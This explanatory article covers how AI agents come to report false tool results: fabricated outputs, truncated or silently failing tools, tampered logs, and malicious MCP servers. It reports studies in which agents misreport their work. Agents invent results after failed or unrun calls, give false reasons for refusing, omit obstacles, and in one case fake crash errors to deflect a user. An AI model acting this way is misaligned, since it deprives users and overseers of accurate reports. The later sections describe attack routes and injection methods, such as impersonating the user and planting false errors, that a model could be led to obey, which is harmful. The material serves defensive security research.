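# Security risks from fabricated and tampered tool results in AI agents

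## What happens between an agent's command and the report a person reads?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It requests an action, reads the result and decides what to do next. Developers use agents to write and test software, and administrators use them to run servers and search logs. The model produces only text, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out each request and returns the result as text. A person who asks an agent a question often sees only the final report, and so relies on both the result the model read and the model's report of it.

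Either the tool's result or the model's report of it can be wrong. A program may return half of what it should, an intruder may have edited the data, or the model may describe a result it never received. In each case, the report can read exactly like a true one. In security work, a false report that all is well can end the search for an intruder.

Suppose an administrator asks an agent whether anyone logged in to a server from an outside address in the last day. The server's log for that day has 120 lines. Lines 71, 88 and 104 show such logins, so the right answer is yes.

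### From the question to the report

The harness first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will read. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the prompt contains standing instructions, a description of each tool, notes on the working environment and then the user's question (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). OpenAI, the administrator and the people who configured the agent have therefore all written part of it.

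The model continues this text. If it needs something from the machine, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments. Here the argument is a command that prints the day's login records. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The call has no effect until other software acts on it. For most tools, that software is the application a developer has built; web search and a few others run on Anthropic's own servers. The model's choice of command already limits the result, since a command that asks for the first 50 lines cannot return line 71.

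Next the harness runs the command or refuses to. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that rejects destructive commands by default and stops any command after 120 seconds unless the model has asked for a different limit. If a command times out, the model gets whatever it had printed by then, with a note that it timed out. In the login example, the printed text has several sources. The server's software wrote the log lines and included details that people typed when they tried to log in, such as user names. The program that reads the log then selects and arranges the lines.

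The harness can change a program's output before giving it to the model as the tool result, the text that represents the outcome of the model's call. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists cleaning and shortening results among a harness's jobs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passes on a successful command's full output up to roughly 30,000 characters, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. Past that, the model gets a short preview from the start of the output and the path of a file that holds all of it, and must open the file to see the rest. A log of 120 ordinary lines would fit within the limit, but a busy server's log might not, and the preview would then leave out logins late in the day.

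The owner of the machine can also intervene here. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* documents hooks, programs that users attach to set points in Claude Code's operation. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Hooks*, a hook has been able to replace the output of any tool since May 2026. A company might use one to strip passwords out of results. The model works from the replacement, whatever its purpose.

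The harness now adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops making calls and writes a message to the user, which in this example is the report on the logins. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far, so a report late in a session may rest on a condensed version of an earlier result. In Claude Code, the main agent can delegate work to a sub-agent, which has its own separate context and returns a single text. The main agent sees none of the sub-agent's calls or their outputs, so if a sub-agent searched the log, the main agent's only evidence is the text it returned. Another kind of hook, also new in May 2026, can alter or hide the model's text, including the final message, as it is displayed on the screen.

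*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) states that without a tool interface, the model "neither perceives nor alters the environment". Unlike an administrator, who can check a doubtful printout on another screen, the model can check a tool result only by issuing another call, and that result also comes back through the harness.

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, put the same point formally. They write *s* for the true state of the environment, *o* for an observation, which is a partial view of *s*, and *b* for the belief state, the agent's own picture of its environment. The agent cannot observe *s* directly. It updates *b* as observations arrive, and it forms its next plan *p* from that belief and the user's goal *g*:

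*p* = Φ(*b*, *g*)

Φ is the agent's reasoning. In the login example, *s* includes the 120 lines on the server's disk, and *o* is the text that came back. If 50 lines came back with no sign that the log had been cut, the model has no direct way to tell them from a complete 50-line log.

Such gaps occur even when every program works as intended. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a process does, what the harness records and what the agent reports. The researchers ran 156 commands that normally ask a question before acting, such as whether to proceed, and closed the channel through which an answer would arrive. Eighteen returned the success code without doing their task. One was a delete command that asks for confirmation, and it left the files in place. Seven of the eight harnesses they tested also close that channel when no terminal is attached.

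### Four routes to "no suspicious logins"

The administrator's agent could report "no suspicious logins" for at least four reasons. The table shows what the server's log and the harness's record of the result would contain in each case.

| What went wrong | Log on the server | Result in the harness's record | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command never ran | 120 lines, three outside logins | None | Fabricated result |
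| Only the first 50 lines came back | 120 lines, three outside logins | 50 lines, no outside logins | Faulty result |
| An attacker removed the three lines | 117 lines, no outside logins | 117 lines, no outside logins | Tampered result |
| The summary left the logins out | 120 lines, three outside logins | 120 lines, three outside logins | Misreported true result |

A fabricated result is one that the model presents as a tool's output although no tool returned it. The model may have made no call, or the harness may have refused the call and the model reported an outcome anyway. In either case, the administrator reads about a log search that never took place. The report is not necessarily a lie in the human sense, because a language model can produce the sentence that usually follows a log search even if no search was run.

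A faulty result is a real tool result that is wrong or incomplete by accident. Here the agent did search the log, and the 50 lines it received are genuine. The model's own command, the harness or the service that stores the log could have cut the output short. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited 15 tools and found that most of the problems were in services, or the software wrapped around them, that gave a valid response but exposed only part of the underlying data. The tally is meant as an illustration, not a measure of how common the problem is.

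A result can also be faulty because the service answered a different question. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent a commercial people-search service several versions of one query. With the job level written as "vp", the service found 28,417 people at companies within a given size range. With "vice_president", a term outside the service's vocabulary, it found none. When the researchers kept "vp" but wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the count rose to 160,884, the same as with no size range, because the service had dropped the condition without notice. All of these responses carried the usual success code.

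Li and colleagues then looked for what predicts this behaviour across 27 vendors. Where a service's formal description specified the permitted values in a form software can check, all 111 malformed queries produced a proper error. Where the rule appeared only in text for human readers, 44 of 61 failed silently. The researchers work for Monid, whose service carried the calls, and the sample covers only vendors reachable through it, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The same failure could affect the login question. If the agent searches for connections labelled "external" and the logging system labels them "outside", the search returns an empty result, which looks as if there were no such connections.

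A tampered result is a tool result whose content an attacker has altered or written. Suppose the intruder gained control of the server and deleted the three lines before the agent read the file. The command ran, the harness passed on everything it received, and the model summarised it correctly. The result matches the file, but the file no longer records everything that happened that day. An attacker might instead change the text on its way from the server to the model, and the file on disk would still have all 120 lines.

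A "false result" can come from a fault or from tampering, and the model may see identical text in both cases. The cause still matters for anyone designing a defence. Cutting the output at line 50 hides whatever comes later, but a command for the remaining lines will reveal the logins. An intruder removes the lines that matter from the log itself, so searching it again returns the same 117 results.

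In the last case, the result was correct and all 120 lines reached the model, but the model left the three logins out of its summary. This is a misreported true result. *FAMA* (2026), which examines how agents built on open-source models fail, lists a closely related error in which the agent does not correctly extract relevant information that is present in earlier tool responses. A few relevant lines, such as these three out of 120, are easy to miss in long, loosely structured output.

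Moore (2026) warns in *Deeper Dive* that requesting a tool, executing it and using its result correctly are three different things. This distinction separates the command that never ran from the careless summary, but it does not cover the edited log, where the agent did all three properly and the answer was still false. Comparing the report with the harness's record would expose both the invented search and the omitted logins, provided that the model cannot alter the record (a record with that protection is a receipt). Comparing the record with the log on the server would expose the missing 70 lines. Neither comparison would reveal the deleted lines, so the administrator would need evidence from somewhere the intruder could not reach, such as a copy of the log on another machine.

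### False data and hidden instructions

Security writing about agents pays much attention to a different attack, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The agent loop allows this because tool results join the same prompt as the user's instructions. Codex labels a result as the output of a particular call and gives other messages roles that indicate how much weight they should have. The labels guide the model, but it still reads the text. A log could plausibly carry such an attack, because someone who attempts a login chooses the user name that the server records and could fill that field with instructions for an agent.

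False data changes what the agent believes, whereas a hidden instruction changes what it tries to do. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, deleting three log lines corrupts the agent's beliefs, *b*. The agent still competently pursues the administrator's goal, *g*, but with false beliefs about the server. An injected instruction replaces *g* with the attacker's goal, and the agent may start copying files or changing settings that the administrator never asked it to touch.

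An instruction planted in the log and an edited log can lead the agent to report the same sentence. If the log contained an instruction to report no suspicious logins, the three lines would still be in the result, and a person who opened the record could find both them and the instruction. The edited log contains 117 genuine lines, none of them addressed to the agent, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would find nothing.

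### Alerts and triage

Many organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches their systems for attacks. Detection software raises an alert when recorded activity matches one of its rules, for example a login from an unfamiliar address. Most alerts are harmless, because legitimate work often fits a suspicious pattern. Sorting them is called triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage of triage as a choice between closing an alert and escalating it for deeper analysis. Analysts at large organisations face tens of thousands of alerts a day, which explains the interest in handing the work to agents.

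Tsegai and colleagues tested five agent designs, all using the same model, on 1,247 alerts from the replayed records of a four-day attack. The agents could search those records before deciding on each alert. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the 225 alerts that belonged to the attack. The agents did worst when their searches found nothing, with four of the five designs dismissing at least 88% of the attack alerts in those cases. An empty result shows only that one search found no match, but the agents often treated it as grounds to close the case, which an intruder could exploit. The percentages may not hold for other intrusions, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from automated scanning of websites.

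The empty results in that test came from the agents' own choice of searches. An intruder can deliberately cause the same result by deleting the three login lines. Detection software may already have raised an alert when the login happened, but the triage agent then searches the log, finds no outside address and closes the alert. This gives the SOC false reassurance, a report of safety that the evidence does not support, and the closed alert may get no further review.

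## Why do agents report results that no tool returned?

A triage agent can also close an alert when no search has been run. Suppose the administrator's agent writes a command to print the login records, then writes "no suspicious logins" before the harness has run the command. If the harness accepts that text as the final report, the administrator reads a conclusion based on no data, even though nobody has altered the log and every program works.

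Models tend to write whatever usually follows a tool call such as a log search, but that alone does not explain why some agents invent results in over 40% of their runs and others almost never do. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the rate also depends on how the harness reads the model's output, what a failing tool returns and which replies the instructions allow. Most of these experiments used small or older models, so they are better evidence about causes than about how often today's agents invent results.

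### An answer written before the search

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models with simulated tools, including a weather service and a calendar. The models and the harness communicated in plain text. A line starting with "Action" requested a tool, and a line starting with "Final Answer" ended the run. A harness of this type can stop the model after it requests an action and make it wait for the result, but Gurram's did not. If one response contained both lines, the harness took the answer and ended the run without executing the action.

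Gurram counted a run as containing an invention if the final answer reported a result or claimed a completed action when no tool had returned anything. Refusals, blank answers and statements of intent did not count. Inventions occurred in 0% of runs for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, and eight of the 13 models fell between 6.5% and 18%. Each figure is based on 200 runs, except for three models with 50 runs each. The figures are lower bounds because the counting rule missed about three in ten of the cases identified by a second language model acting as judge. By the judge's count, Gemini-2.0-Flash invented results in 65.5% of its runs.

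These runs came from an experiment on a different error, in which the harness replaced one argument of the first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The swap is unlikely to have caused the fabricated results, because these runs executed no tool calls for it to change. In runs without the swap, a separate check of the logs classified 51.0% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers as fabricated.

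According to the logs, models invented results by writing an action and a final answer in the same response. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which the nine proprietary models made no tool call. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, called a tool in 61% of its runs in this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling, where a tool call is a separate structured item instead of a line of text. This comparison doesn't measure how often the model invented results, but a model that has called a tool at least has something to report.

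The harness made it possible for models to invent results, but how often they did so depended on the model. The judge found an invented result in 29 of the 120 runs where GPT-4o-mini made no tool call, and in 28 of the 30 where GPT-4.1-mini made none.

Simulated tools do not seem to be the reason. In a smaller trial, four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. They gave a confident answer without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real tools.

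Several of the 13 models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-2.0-Flash, are generations older than those on sale in late 2026, and the harness also left out each tool's parameter names. Codex and Claude Code use structured calls and keep looping as long as the model makes them, so this failure should be much rarer there. For harnesses that read actions from plain text, Gurram suggests stopping the model after each action or rejecting any final answer that follows an action the harness has not run.

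Ordinary testing can miss fabricated results. Gurram scored the same 306 runs of Gemini-2.0-Flash in two ways. A text comparison that looked for words from a reference answer passed 63.4% of them, because an invented answer can still contain those words, as when a made-up weather report for Mumbai mentions Mumbai. A check of which tools had run and whether the answer matched their output passed 5.6%. In an earlier analysis, the same model had seemed to "reject" 95% of the corrupted arguments because it had called so few tools that there were almost no arguments to corrupt.

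### Failed tools and missing values

An agent can also invent a result when a tool call runs but returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* with 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as the balance of a named bank account or the processor load on a server. The model had to call a tool, which always returned an unusable response, and repeating the call gave the same response. Since the accounts and servers did not exist, the model could not know the answers from its training.

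A second model sorted the replies into four groups. An honest report withholds the value and blames the failed tool. An unfaithful refusal also withholds it, but gives a false reason, for example that the assistant has no access to account balances when the tool exists to look them up. A hedged reply gives a value with a warning, and a fabrication gives one without. With *N* trials, of which *N*<sub>F</sub> end in fabrication and *N*<sub>U</sub> in an unfaithful refusal, the dishonest rate is

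DR = (*N*<sub>F</sub> + *N*<sub>U</sub>) / *N*

The main results cover 688 of the questions. The other 336 asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so when a model gave that as its reason for refusing, the reason was true.

Gemini-2.5-flash had a dishonest rate of 14.10% when given a typical instruction to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The rate depended almost entirely on the form of the failure. Each row of the table covers 86 questions.

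| What the tool returned | Status it gave | Dishonest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| Response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| Response without the needed field | OK | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired information | OK | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | OK | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |

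The model reported the failure every time the response carried an error status. It made mistakes when the status was "ok" and it had to infer that the value was missing or useless. A log service that times out is therefore less dangerous for the administrator's agent than one that returns an empty field with a success status.

The high rates in the last two rows include replies that pass on the unusable text as the answer, such as "the balance is [REDACTED]", as well as replies that invent a value, such as a sum of money. Few people would be misled by the first kind. The share of replies that invent a value may be much lower than 45.3%.

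The wording of the instructions had a smaller effect. The dishonest rate was 10.17% with no instruction about tool output and 12.06% with a stricter version of the typical instruction. Sethi and colleagues also tried the standard prompts of three frameworks for building agents. The rate was 12.06% with smolagents, 13.41% with LlamaIndex and 24.67% with CrewAI, whose prompt has the strongest wording requiring a final answer. The LlamaIndex and CrewAI rates come from a simplified procedure in which the model did not call the tool live. They read the prompts of nine frameworks in all and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

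For three other models, Sethi and colleagues report changes in the fabrication rate instead of full rates. Replacing the prompt that had no instruction about tools with the typical prompt raised fabrication by 17.49 percentage points on gemini-2.5-flash-lite, 15.33 on gpt-oss-20b and 6.24 on gpt-oss-120b. An instruction to verify the response lowered fabrication on all three. The direction of the effect is therefore the same across four models, although all four are relatively light.

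The remedy that worked best let the model report a failure instead of answering. Sethi and colleagues told it to begin each reply with a line stating whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED. The dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 replies improving and one getting worse. Telling the model to verify the response, without giving it a way to report failure, lowered the rate only to 6.54% when they added the instruction to the original prompt, and to 4.51% when it replaced the instruction to rely on the tool.

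They conclude that the missing failure state is what matters, which is plausible because a model told to answer has no approved way to decline. However, some of the gain may come from the added text's list of failures to look for, including nulls, redacted placeholders and unreadable text, which closely matches the categories in the test. The improvement was also smaller with the frameworks' own prompts, where the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI (measured on half of the subject areas), from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents.

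Ordinary software can also read the status line and treat a missing one as a warning. When the model reported a failure there, the rest of its reply was honest in more than 99.6% of cases. When it left the line out, it fabricated in 45.8% to 49.1%. Every tool response in the test was unusable, so the test did not measure how often a model would wrongly report a failure after receiving a good value. The judge, gemini-2.5-pro, belongs to the same family as the main model, and a person checked only 30 of its labels.

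### Partial data taken as complete

A response cut off before the value was among the least harmful failures in that test, because the model could detect that the value was missing. A cut is more harmful when it leaves something that looks complete. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a study from November, partial data produced more wrong answers than any other fault.

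The researchers gave four agents 30 tasks that involved real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. They introduced nine types of fault. Some, such as a locked database, cleared up on about half of the retries, while others, such as a file the agent had no permission to read, were permanent. Each task had another route to the answer. The agents completed 2,100 runs with a fault assigned, 525 for each model, and a judge compared every final answer with the correct one.

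| Agent | Correct | Failure reported, or no result stated | Wrong answer stated as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

An agent's success rate is a poor predictor of how it fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from faults almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave more than three times as many wrong answers, and when it failed, it was much less likely to report the failure. Haiku was correct nearly twice as often as the larger Llama model, but the two gave wrong answers at about the same rate.

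Kaynar and colleagues call the last column "fabrication", but it covers any wrong answer that the agent asserts as fact, which is broader than the definition of a fabricated result given earlier. If a tool returns half of a sales table and the agent adds up those rows correctly, the total counts as fabrication even though every number behind it came from a tool. In the login example, a report of "no suspicious logins" based on the first 50 lines would also count. The 17.3% is therefore the rate of confident errors after a fault, and the share of results that the agents invented must be smaller.

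The type of fault made a large difference to the outcome:

| Fault | Correct | Failure reported, or no result stated | Wrong answer stated as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data returned as a success | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 27.8% | 13.9% |
| Login to the service required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
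| Program exited with an error | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| File or resource not found | 58.6% | 30.3% | 11.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

Even the 38.3% for partial data probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the fault was applied, it changed nothing. In some of these, for example, the tool had returned a single row that could not be shortened. The success rate after a denied permission was low because the test did not allow agents to repair the permissions themselves. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smaller Llama model reached only 4.2%.

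Fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in wrong answers, and the choice of model explains 3.8%. Much of the variation between runs has other causes, perhaps the task or chance.

The runs with permanent faults give little support to the idea that agents invent answers out of something like desperation after repeatedly trying a broken tool. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times gave a wrong answer in 7.0% of 129 runs and reported the failure, or stated no result, in 82.2%. Those that repeated it once or not at all gave a wrong answer in 20.7% of 1,322 runs.

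The mix of faults may explain much of the difference in wrong answers between runs with few retries and runs with many, so the difference does not show that retrying makes an agent honest. When a tool returns partial data, the call appears to succeed and the agent sees no failure to retry. All of these runs therefore fall in the low-retry group, and many of them end in wrong answers. Among runs blocked by a permission or login error, the rate of wrong answers was similar however often the agent retried, between 11% and 15%.

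In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed output, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in a wrong answer. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts a false result as valid when it first sees it, without retrying or flagging it. The agent repeated the call more than once in only 55 runs, too few to show whether checking again would have helped.

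They also tested the effect of the returned text alone, by keeping the fault at the same point of the same tasks and varying only the text. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit statement that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the explicit statement. The rate for the smaller Llama model, the weakest agent, barely changed, from 37% to 33%.

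Writing out their reasoning before acting, a step known as chain of thought, helped the agents notice when they had failed. Without this step, the rate of wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and with partial data from 38% to 52%. The share of correct answers barely changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%. The reasoning seems to have led the agents to admit failure instead of giving a wrong answer, which makes it a safeguard even where it does not improve their success rate.

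An instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value had a more limited effect. It lowered the overall rate to 13.7%, mostly by reducing cases that followed explicit errors. It did not lower the rate for partial data, which was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. A second model that monitored the agents also helped least with partial data. These results limit what we can expect from the status line that Sethi and colleagues tested. A model can report a failure if a value is blank or garbled, but if it treats 50 lines of a longer log as the whole log, it would write OK.

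### Rules that leave no honest answer

Instructions that rule out every truthful reply can also lead an agent to make things up. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a banking assistant built on GPT-4o that was told to help customers, stay in character and keep its rules secret. During a trial, a user threatened that its connection would "die" unless it gave out information. The assistant replied with a fake software crash error, with memory addresses, and repeated it twice more. It went back to normal once the user offered to continue with a one-time password.

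The three J.P. Morgan researchers then tried to produce such inventions on purpose. They placed GPT-4o in a bank setting where a controller blocked the action the customer wanted, and had a second model play the customer, who grew increasingly frustrated. They removed the agent's honest options in steps. They took away the billing data, told the agent that it did not know the bank's policies, and later forbade it to withdraw anything it had said.

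GPT-4o replied honestly as long as an honest reply was possible. Across 360 turns at the four mildest levels, the researchers found no invented obstacles, although the model sometimes revealed data or dropped its role. It began inventing obstacles once the billing data was gone. The agent's prompt described a single screen with a loading symbol, but the agent told the customer about a delayed hand-off between the customer records and a billing module, making up both the module and the delay.

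Six of the eight longer sessions, which had 60 turns each, contained invented results. Those six had between one and 30 affected turns each. The first appeared between turn 11 and turn 32, so a short test could easily have missed them.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the agent the correct balance partway through a conversation. The agent used it when it had not yet invented anything, but ignored it after three or more turns of invention. The researchers suggest there may be a point of no return, after which the agent ignores corrections. However, they ran only six trials, one for each condition, and two were at the level where the prompt forbids the agent to retract earlier claims. In those two, the agent may have ignored the new balance only because it was following the prompt.

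This evidence shows that the behaviour can occur, but reveals little about how often it does. It comes from one old model, under rules the researchers designed to make honesty impossible. Some of the pressure also steered the agent towards this behaviour, since one step allowed it to offer plausible explanations and the next hinted at this kind of strategy. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that ordinary company rules combined with a routine outage also leave an agent with no honest reply, but they did not measure this in working systems. In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, where a truthful reply was always available, false reasons for refusing made up at most 1.74% of replies. An operator can keep a truthful reply available by letting the agent say that it cannot complete a request.

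### System cards and user reports

Developers test for some of these failures before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. The most direct test is to give a model a task for which it has no tool. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises one such test from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The test has 500 prompts that call for running code, reading files, issuing shell commands or querying a database, none of which the model can do in the test.

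Mythos Preview invented nothing on 84.8% of the prompts, compared with 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for the later Opus 4.6, so newer models did not always fabricate less. The earlier models often wrote both a tool call and its result, as if a shell or database had responded. Mythos Preview's replies tended to state that it lacked the tool and offer an alternative.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% on the same test, according to the news article *Anthropic Claude Opus 4 7 has a 92 honesty rate fewer hallucinations* (2026), so it still invented something on about one prompt in ten. The prompts are designed to elicit made-up results, and an agent in normal use has most of the tools it needs, so this figure doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 invents results at work.

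In *how do you know an llm actually used its tools*, an informal test on a web forum, a model with no tools was asked about Apple's share price. Its reasoning included the false claim that it had a stock-price tool, and it then gave a price to the cent. Llama 4 responded to the same question that it could not look up current prices. One prompt is not enough to rank the two models, but neither a harness error nor a broken tool explains the first model's invented price.

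Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports markedly better honesty when the model works as an agent. It was much less likely than any earlier model to fail to mention flawed code. The card also describes five cases in which Opus 4.8 fell short of a human researcher, and labels two of them fabrication. Anthropic chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

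OpenAI's cards now cover this kind of behaviour too. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) includes sections called "Blocker Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". The card for the later GPT-6.2 models, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Omitting an obstacle misreports what happened without inventing a result, but it may mislead the reader just as much about whether the work is done.

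Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, after these measurements (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*). Scores for Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview may not apply to the newer models.

Users have also reported made-up tool results in everyday work. yurukusa (2026) cites several open reports from Claude Code's public issue tracker in *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?*, an independent page from early June. In the most specific report, number 63538, a user says that when the model issues several tool calls together and some are cancelled or seem to return nothing, it makes up the missing output and sometimes an instruction from the user. Another report, number 63884, describes Opus 4.8 as inventing results.

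These user reports do not establish what causes the problem or how often it occurs. They do not contradict the system card, because a model can be more honest on average and still fail under particular conditions. The condition in the first report, a partly cancelled group of calls, deserves its own test. Gurram, Sethi and colleagues, and Kaynar and colleagues all studied what happens when one call fails or never runs. When only part of a group is cancelled, the model has some real results and may make up the missing ones to match.

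## Who can alter a result before the agent reads it?

A model can invent a result without an attacker's help, but to tamper with a real one, someone must be able to add or change text somewhere between the data and the model. The result of the administrator's login search may pass through several such points. Strangers wrote parts of the log, the server runs the command, a separate program may fetch the output, and an outside service may carry it to the model.

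The table follows a result along this path. "Laboratory" means that researchers attacked agents they had set up themselves.

| Point on the path | Access an attacker needs | What the attacker can change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text inside a genuine result | A way to publish a page, send an email or fill in a field that a program records | Their own text, but not the rest of the result | Laboratory attacks |
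| Machine that runs the command | Control of the machine, through a break-in or a poisoned software package | Files, programs and what they print | Poisoned packages in real use |
| Tool server | A server that the user installs, or control of an existing one | Everything the server returns | Laboratory attacks; malicious add-ons published for real agents |
| Relay between harness and model | Control of the relay | Messages in both directions | Laboratory attacks; real relays that rewrote tool calls |
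| Stored notes | A way to write to the agent's memory or documents | What the agent reads in later sessions | Laboratory attacks |

### Text that outsiders wrote

Planting text inside a genuine result requires the least access. An attacker can publish a web page, send an email or comment on a document, then wait for an agent to fetch it. Error messages can also carry planted text, because a program that rejects a file often quotes part of it. Agents that debug software from logs and error reports therefore read a lot of text written by strangers.

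*ToolHazard* (2026), which tests agents in simulated working environments, lets an attacker in this position modify emails, documents, database records and similar content, but not the user's question, the standing instructions, the tools or the model. An intruder who plants text in the log's user-name field cannot remove line 71 that way. To get a report of "no suspicious logins", they would have to make the model disregard the three lines, using either a false explanation or a hidden instruction.

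*ToolHazard* counts an attack as successful only if an instruction leads the agent to take an unintended or unsafe action, so a false explanation that the agent merely believes would not count. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026), a study of attacks on personal agents, separates planted text from attacks in which someone controls the tool's output. Controlling the output requires more access, and it lets the attacker omit information.

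### The machine that runs the command

An intruder who controls the server can delete log lines, or leave the log intact and replace the program that prints it. Rootkits, a type of malicious software, have long used the second method to hide intruders' files and processes from human administrators. If the harness runs on the same machine, the intruder may be able to edit the harness's records as well. In Claude Code, someone who can change the user's settings could add a hook that replaces a tool's output. If the agent runs on the administrator's laptop and connects to the server remotely, the intruder can't reach the agent's record, but that record would still contain the false output.

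Attackers can also get their code onto a machine without breaking into it. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), agent software depends on dozens of packages written by other people. An attacker can give a malicious package a name close to that of a popular one, take over a maintainer's account or hide malicious code in an update.

In March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used program for forwarding requests to models, appeared on the main public repository for Python packages and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*). The case shows that attackers' code can reach machines in the agent supply chain. Code running there could technically fake a command's output, although the LiteLLM attackers were after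 secrets.

### Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In MCP, the host is the application that runs the agent, and servers are programs that each offer one or more tools. The host communicates with each server through a component called a client.

The client first requests a list of tools from the server and puts their names and descriptions into the model's prompt. When the model calls a tool, the client forwards the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The server's owner therefore controls text that the model reads both before and after a call.

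The standard covers the format of a response, so a false response can comply with it. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) gives the example of a compromised server that changes a safety check's result from "true" to "false". Like the edited log, that response contains no instruction for a filter to find.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested what happens when an agent uses tools from a malicious server. They modified 304 working tools from a public directory to create 405 malicious ones. Ten models worked on 65 ordinary tasks in ten fields, such as travel and academic search. Across about 2,000 test cases, the researchers used 12 types of attack to try to make the agent do one of six harmful things, such as altering stored data. The tools really ran, and the researchers checked the agent's workspace afterwards to see whether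 the harm had occurred.

Three of the attacks use the tool's response. In user impersonation, the attacker writes the response as if it came from the user and sets a new task. In a false error, the attacker claims that the call failed and that the agent must follow an instruction to get the result. In tool transfer, the attacker claims that another tool has replaced this one. Zhang and colleagues tested tool transfer with a second tool that requested information it did not need, and counted the attack as successful when the agent supplied that information.

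The table gives the success rate of each attack, with the models ordered by how many of the user's tasks they completed while under attack.

| Model | User impersonation | False error | Transfer to a second tool | All 12 attack types | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.6% | 85.3% | 76.3% | 60.9% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 75.0% | 37.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.9% | 65.9% | 87.5% | 52.5% | 73.9% |
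| GPT-4o-mini | 91.8% | 64.9% | 93.8% | 58.6% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.9% | 27.2% | 70.0% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.6% | 66.6% | 16.3% | 47.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.0% | 17.1% | 43.8% | 23.4% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 19.0% | 23.8% | 19.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.1% | 25.9% | 8.8% | 27.1% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.5% | 19.0% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 32.1% |
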